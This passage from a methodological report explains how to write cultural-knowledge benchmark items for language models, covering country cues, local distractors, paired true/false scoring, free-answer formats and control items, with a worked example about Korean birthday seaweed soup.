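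Writers can also rely on the language to indicate the country, while giving each item one correct answer. More than 350 researchers wrote items this way for *Global PIQA*, most of them directly in languages they speak. Each item has a prompt and two possible solutions. The official set contains 100 items in each of 136 language varieties. Varieties such as Brazilian Portuguese have separate codes, which narrow down the country better than the language alone.

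The organisers labelled an item culturally specific if it met at least one of three criteria:

- It uses words that don't translate well into English, such as the name of a local dish or brand.
- It describes particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings.
- Its correct solution probably varies by region because of local norms, laws or customs.

By this definition, 59.9 percent of the items are culturally specific, but only the last criterion requires the answer to depend on the culture. A question about how to keep a local dumpling from sticking to the steamer would meet the first criterion, even though steam works the same way everywhere. A test of customs should report such items separately.

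The organisers asked writers to make the two solutions as similar as possible. Where enough items remained, they also dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than 25 bytes, or roughly 25 English letters. Making the solutions similar is a good defence against cues. If two solutions to a problem with a Korean dish differ only in one step, the dish's name fits both and can't help a model choose. But with only two solutions, a model that guesses blindly is right half the time.

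The contributors' experience is also a reason to be cautious about using models to draft items. Sixteen of the 146 groups did this, and only two reported the share of drafts they kept, which was 14.6 percent for one and 22.0 percent for the other. A group working in Tamil found the drafts "consistently inadequate".

### Rewriting items without the country

Removing mentions of countries from an existing test takes less work than writing a new one. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* gives the most detailed example, a rewrite of part of BLEND. The researchers kept questions with an answer from at least one of eight countries, took BLEND's translations into those countries' languages, and had GPT-5.2 delete every mention of a country or region. GPT-5.2 also translated the answer options, which existed only in English. This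 produced 1,980 multiple-choice items in each language from 393 questions.

A newer model then checked 30 items per language, 240 in all. The researchers reviewed every item it flagged and 5 percent of those it passed. They found that the country remained in four items (1.67 percent) and that 7.08 percent had small errors in the translated options.

That check covers explicit cues, but it doesn't show whether the neutral questions still have a correct answer, and many can't. In one example from the rewriting instructions, "Which city in Mexico hosts festivals the most?" becomes "Which city hosts festivals the most?" The new question is grammatical and names no country, but when the options are cities from four countries, none of them is a defensible answer.

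#### Measuring agreement when no answer is correct

The researchers therefore measured consistency, meaning whether a model chooses the same option in all eight languages. They used a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several people who sort the same things into categories. Here the languages take the place of the people:

$$
\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}
$$

$P_o$ is the share of language pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often the model uses each option. If 70 percent of pairs agree and 25 percent would agree by chance, kappa is 0.6. In the researchers' version, an invalid reply never counts as agreement, so a model can't raise its score by giving invalid replies. Kappa was 0.31 for a small Qwen model, 0.41 for a Llama model and 0.58 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

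A consistent model may still be wrong, since it could give a Mexican user the American answer in every language. To test for this, the researchers restored the country, for example by telling the model that it was a person from Mexico. The models then chose the specified country's option 42 to 58 percent of the time. Country-neutral items are useful for studying consistency and defaults, but the researchers could mark answers right or wrong only after restoring the country.

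#### Clues that survive the rewriting

Khanuja and colleagues rewrote statements about 22 countries for their work on steering. Much of their material came from a collection built by searching for country names, so each sentence in it contained a name or a variant. Anyone removing these names has to catch "American", "USA" and "US" as well as "United States". Some sentences contain no other cultural knowledge, such as one in the original collection about Canadian whisky being made in Canada.

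After removing the names, the team trained a simple classifier to identify the country from a model's internal states. It scored 53.2 percent on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed and false identifications and gives every country equal weight. Random guessing would score about 4.5 percent. A perfect score was impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many countries.

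Leftover names and cultural knowledge can both help the classifier, so the result does not mean that the rewriting failed. A model that has learned that Koreans eat seaweed soup on their birthdays can connect a statement about this custom to Korea, even without a Korean name in it.

Cues are easier to separate from the knowledge being tested in a question, because the fact should be in the answer and not in the stem. If a model can still name the country from the stem alone, the stem still contains a cue. The options should also be checked, since four Korean dishes will reveal the country even if the stem is neutral. People from two countries should then answer the rewritten question to check whether it now has more than one correct answer.

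Even a question stem that passes may not be neutral for the model. When Khanuja and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 creative writing prompts with no cultural cue, its internal states were closest to those for the United States in 33.1 percent of responses and to those for the United Kingdom in 26.9 percent.

### Naming the country and using local wrong answers

A question meant to test knowledge should normally keep the country's name. The name makes the question answerable, and it stops being a useful hint if all the options belong to that country. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) asked *Macaron*'s annotators for wrong options that are plausible "within the same cultural sphere", so that a model can't find the answer by eliminating foreign ones.

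#### The Arabic procedure

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* uses a more elaborate procedure to produce 992 questions, each in English and Modern Standard Arabic, about behaviour in the 22 countries of the Arab League. The topics come from a list of 200, including greetings, taxis and dress codes.

Each item starts from a behaviour that people in a country prefer, which becomes the correct answer. One distractor describes the opposite behaviour in the same country. The other two describe the same aspect of life in other countries. A language model then rewrites the options under these rules:

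1. Leave the correct answer's wording alone unless it needs a change.
2. Keep one distractor as the opposite of the correct answer.
3. Base the other two on realistic norms from their own countries and, if possible, make them differ from the correct behaviour.
4. Make every option plausible, without naming a country.
5. Replace loaded adjectives such as "modern" or "traditional" with neutral wording.
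6. Delete interpretations such as "it is acceptable" and keep only the behaviour.

The last two rules deal with hints unrelated to geography. An option whose wording labels it disrespectful is easy to reject without knowing the country.

Forty annotators, two or three per country, then reviewed the items. Almost all lived in the country they reviewed. On their advice, the team cut some items to three options because more than one of the four could have been correct. Agreement between annotators was substantial, with a kappa of 0.69.

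The best model tested, Qwen3.6-Plus, correctly answered 80.5 percent of the English items and 76.5 percent of the Arabic ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, scored 49.6 percent in English and 39.4 percent in Arabic.

#### Two weaknesses in the options

Two of the three distractors still come from other countries. These countries share a language and many customs, so the distractors are harder to rule out than tacos in a question about Korea, but a model with only a general idea of a country can still eliminate some of them. The dataset lists alcohol as prohibited in Kuwait, allowed in licensed places in Jordan and widely accepted in Lebanon. In a question about Kuwait, a model could reject the Jordanian and Lebanese options just because it associates Kuwait with strictness.

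The rule about opposites may create another shortcut. If exactly two options contradict each other, one of them is likely to be correct, so a model could guess between those two and score about 50 percent, close to what Jais achieved in English. There is no evidence that Jais did this, but running the test with the options and no questions would show whether the shortcut works. Adding a second pair of opposites would remove the shortcut.

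#### How to write a local distractor

A good distractor matches the correct answer in everything except the fact being tested. For a question about Korean birthday food, good distractors are other Korean dishes that people eat on special occasions. For a question about whether an Indonesian host opens a present right away, they are things Indonesian hosts do with presents in other settings, rather than something implausible like throwing the present away.

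The closer the distractors are to the correct answer, the more likely one of them is also correct for some households. People from the culture should therefore answer the question without seeing the key and mark every option they would accept. The ideal distractor is one that nobody from the culture accepts but people from elsewhere often choose. The writer should replace any distractor that neither people nor models ever choose, because it doesn't make the question harder.

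### The same templates in every country

When each country's questions are written separately, a model may score lower on Ethiopia than on Italy just because the Ethiopian writers asked harder questions. Elsetohy and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with 100 shared templates, such as one asking how many of four gifts are suitable for a wedding in a given country. Two annotators for each of 20 countries filled in the gaps, wrote the options and translated the result into the local language. They could skip templates that made no sense in their country.

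Three other native speakers answered every finished question. All three chose the same answer for 87 to 95 percent of the questions, depending on the country.

A shared template keeps the form of the question constant, but not how much the cue reveals about the answer. The easiest of the 100 templates gives a friend's last name and asks in which country the friend was probably born. The 21 models in the study answered 92.5 percent of these questions correctly on average. The template tests whether a model can infer a country from a name, and the high score measures the strength of that cue. An average meant to measure knowledge of customs should exclude this template.

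Questions that required counting were at the other extreme. Models answered only 37.5 percent of those about wedding gifts correctly. This score may understate what they knew about the gifts, because a model that judges each gift correctly 80 percent of the time will get all four right only about 41 percent of the time, although two mistakes can sometimes cancel out to give the right total.

#### Pairs of true and false statements

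The most useful part of the design for detecting guesses is that each question becomes two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a distractor. The model judges each statement separately, and Elsetohy and colleagues gave credit only if both judgments were right.

| Models | Single statements correct | Both statements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with reasoning | 78.4% | 62.1% |
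| Closed models without reasoning | 71.7% | 48.4% |
| Models with downloadable weights | 56.6% | 18.2% |
| All 21 models | 65.8% | 36.6% |

Random guessing would get 50 percent of single statements right, and both statements right in 25 percent of pairs. The models with downloadable weights did better than chance on single statements but worse on pairs. They must often have given the same answer to both statements in a pair, such as "true" each time, which always gets only one right.

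A model that relied on loose association would accept both statements if both mentioned a Korean dish. Like CulturalBench's true-or-false questions, this format detects such guessing only when the wrong option comes from the same culture as the right one.

### Asking for a free answer

Removing the answer options prevents a model from comparing them. *MSQA* uses this format for 1,064 questions in 11 languages, partly to reduce guessing. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources. Each question had to have a single short answer that would not change over time and require knowledge that made sense only within its culture.

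A model can also decline to answer an open-ended question, so the researchers could count wrong answers separately from missing ones. The table shows results for four of the 21 models they tested, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Correct | No committed answer | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
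| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of correct answers of the four models, but it was also wrong least often. A four-option test would force it to answer the questions it declined, and blind guessing on those would add almost 10 points to its score with no change in its knowledge. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the first and last columns, which penalises both wrong answers and frequent refusals.

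Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence, so asking a model how confident it is will not separate knowledge from guesses.

#### Repeating the question

Repetition is more informative. The researchers drew up to 32 answers to each question and scored the best and the worst of them. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly on each independent try, then over $N$ tries

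$$
P(\text{best correct}) = 1-(1-p)^N \qquad P(\text{worst correct}) = p^N
$$

A model that is right one time in ten has a 97 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries, so a best-of-32 score counts almost any lucky guess as knowledge. The worst-of-$N$ score is very strict, because a model that is right nine times in ten would get eight out of eight tries right only 43 percent of the time. A test writer who wants one figure could report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in, say, at least four of five runs.

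#### The costs of the format

Free-form answers need a grader that accepts different spellings and names for the same thing. MSQA used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which was also one of the models tested and scored highest. The grader only had to check whether each response contained the reference answer, which limits how much it could favour its own responses, but a grader from another company would have been better.

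The rule that each question must have one unchanging answer excludes many everyday customs, because families differ and habits change. The writers also tried their questions on three models and flagged for review those that a model answered correctly in more than three of five runs. Such screening makes a test harder, so its scores are a poor estimate of how much a model knows about ordinary life in a country.

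A model can still guess from a cue when a question has no answer options, as GPT-4 did when it answered *seblak* to questions about food in West Java. The best protection is to write questions whose answer isn't the most famous local example.

### Control items that need no local knowledge

A model may score low on questions in Korean because its Korean is weak, not because it lacks facts about Korea. In one check on *MSQA*, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5 percent, so language probably explained some of the errors. To measure this effect, a test needs control questions in the same languages and format as the cultural ones, but with answers that are the same everywhere.

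*The Masked Advantage* uses such items to calculate the KnowledgeGap, which is the difference in performance between the local language and English on cultural questions, minus the same difference on culture-neutral ones. A small test can use a rougher version based on log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. Log-odds give differences near 0 or 100 percent more weight than equal differences near 50 percent.

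Here is an example with invented scores:

| Items | English | Korean | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean customs | 80% | 74% | −0.34 |
| Culture-neutral | 90% | 78% | −0.93 |

$$
\text{KnowledgeGap} = -0.34 - (-0.93) = 0.59
$$

The model scores lower on questions about Korean customs when they are in Korean rather than English, but its score on neutral questions drops even more. The local language therefore seems to help it recall local facts, once its weaker Korean is taken into account.

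This measure doesn't detect guessing from cues. Zhang and colleagues named the country in both languages, so a model could use the name to guess in either, and the subtraction would cancel much of that advantage. Control items complement local distractors but can't replace them.

Questions in the two sets also need the same number of answer options. *Global PIQA* has a separate set of 103 questions, written to be as culturally neutral as possible and translated into 131 language varieties. These questions have four options each, while those in the main set have two, so directly subtracting one score from the other would be misleading. On the neutral questions, even the best closed model scored 68 points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest, so language alone could explain much of a low score.

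### The birthday question from draft to final form

The original question was what Min-jun's grandmother in Busan serves him for breakfast on his birthday, and seaweed soup was the only Korean option. A writer could turn it into a test of the custom as follows.

1. Write down the fact. People in South Korea traditionally eat seaweed soup on their birthdays. The grandmother, the name and the time of day aren't part of it, so they can go.
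2. Name the country. "In South Korea" settles the answer more firmly than "Busan" and doesn't require the model to work out where Min-jun lives. If that inference is of interest, it deserves an item of its own.
3. Keep the local distractors from the earlier revision: rice-cake soup, red bean porridge and ginseng chicken soup.
4. Write three companion questions. A model could still choose seaweed soup because it is the most everyday of the four. The companions use the same options but ask about New Year, the winter solstice and the hottest days of summer. A model that always chooses seaweed soup now gets one question in four right, and blind guessing gets all four right only once in 256 attempts.
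5. Show the questions to people. At least two who grew up in South Korea should answer without the key and mark any other option they would accept. A reader from elsewhere may notice that "rice-cake soup" contains the word "cake", which could attract an English speaker thinking of birthdays. Printing the Korean names beside the English ones makes this less likely.
6. Test the options alone. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a model with no preference would choose seaweed soup in about six of them. If it does so in 15, with or without the words "South Korea", the distractors need more work.
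7. Prepare the other versions. One is in Korean without the country's name, to measure the explicit–implicit gap. Another asks for a free answer and should say "which soup", since many families also have a cake. A few control items in the same format, in English and Korean, complete the set.

The main question now reads:

> In South Korea, which of these dishes do people traditionally eat on their birthday?
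>
> A. Rice-cake soup (*tteokguk*)  
> B. Ginseng chicken soup (*samgyetang*)  
> C. Seaweed soup (*miyeok-guk*)  
> D. Red bean porridge (*patjuk*)

It is plainer than the original, and the country's name is now its only cue outside the options.

### What a benchmark report should state

Readers can judge how far cues may have raised a score if the report gives four pieces of information for each country:

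- **Cue types:** how many items name the country, how many only suggest it, and how many rely on the language alone.
- **Paired scores:** accuracy on the same items with and without the country stated, including how many changed in each direction. Items that have no single answer without the country belong in a separate count.
- **Options-only baseline:** accuracy when the model sees only the options, and when it sees the options and the country's name, next to the score expected from random guessing.
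- **Distractor origin:** the share of wrong options from the same culture, from neighbouring ones and from elsewhere, with accuracy for items of each kind.
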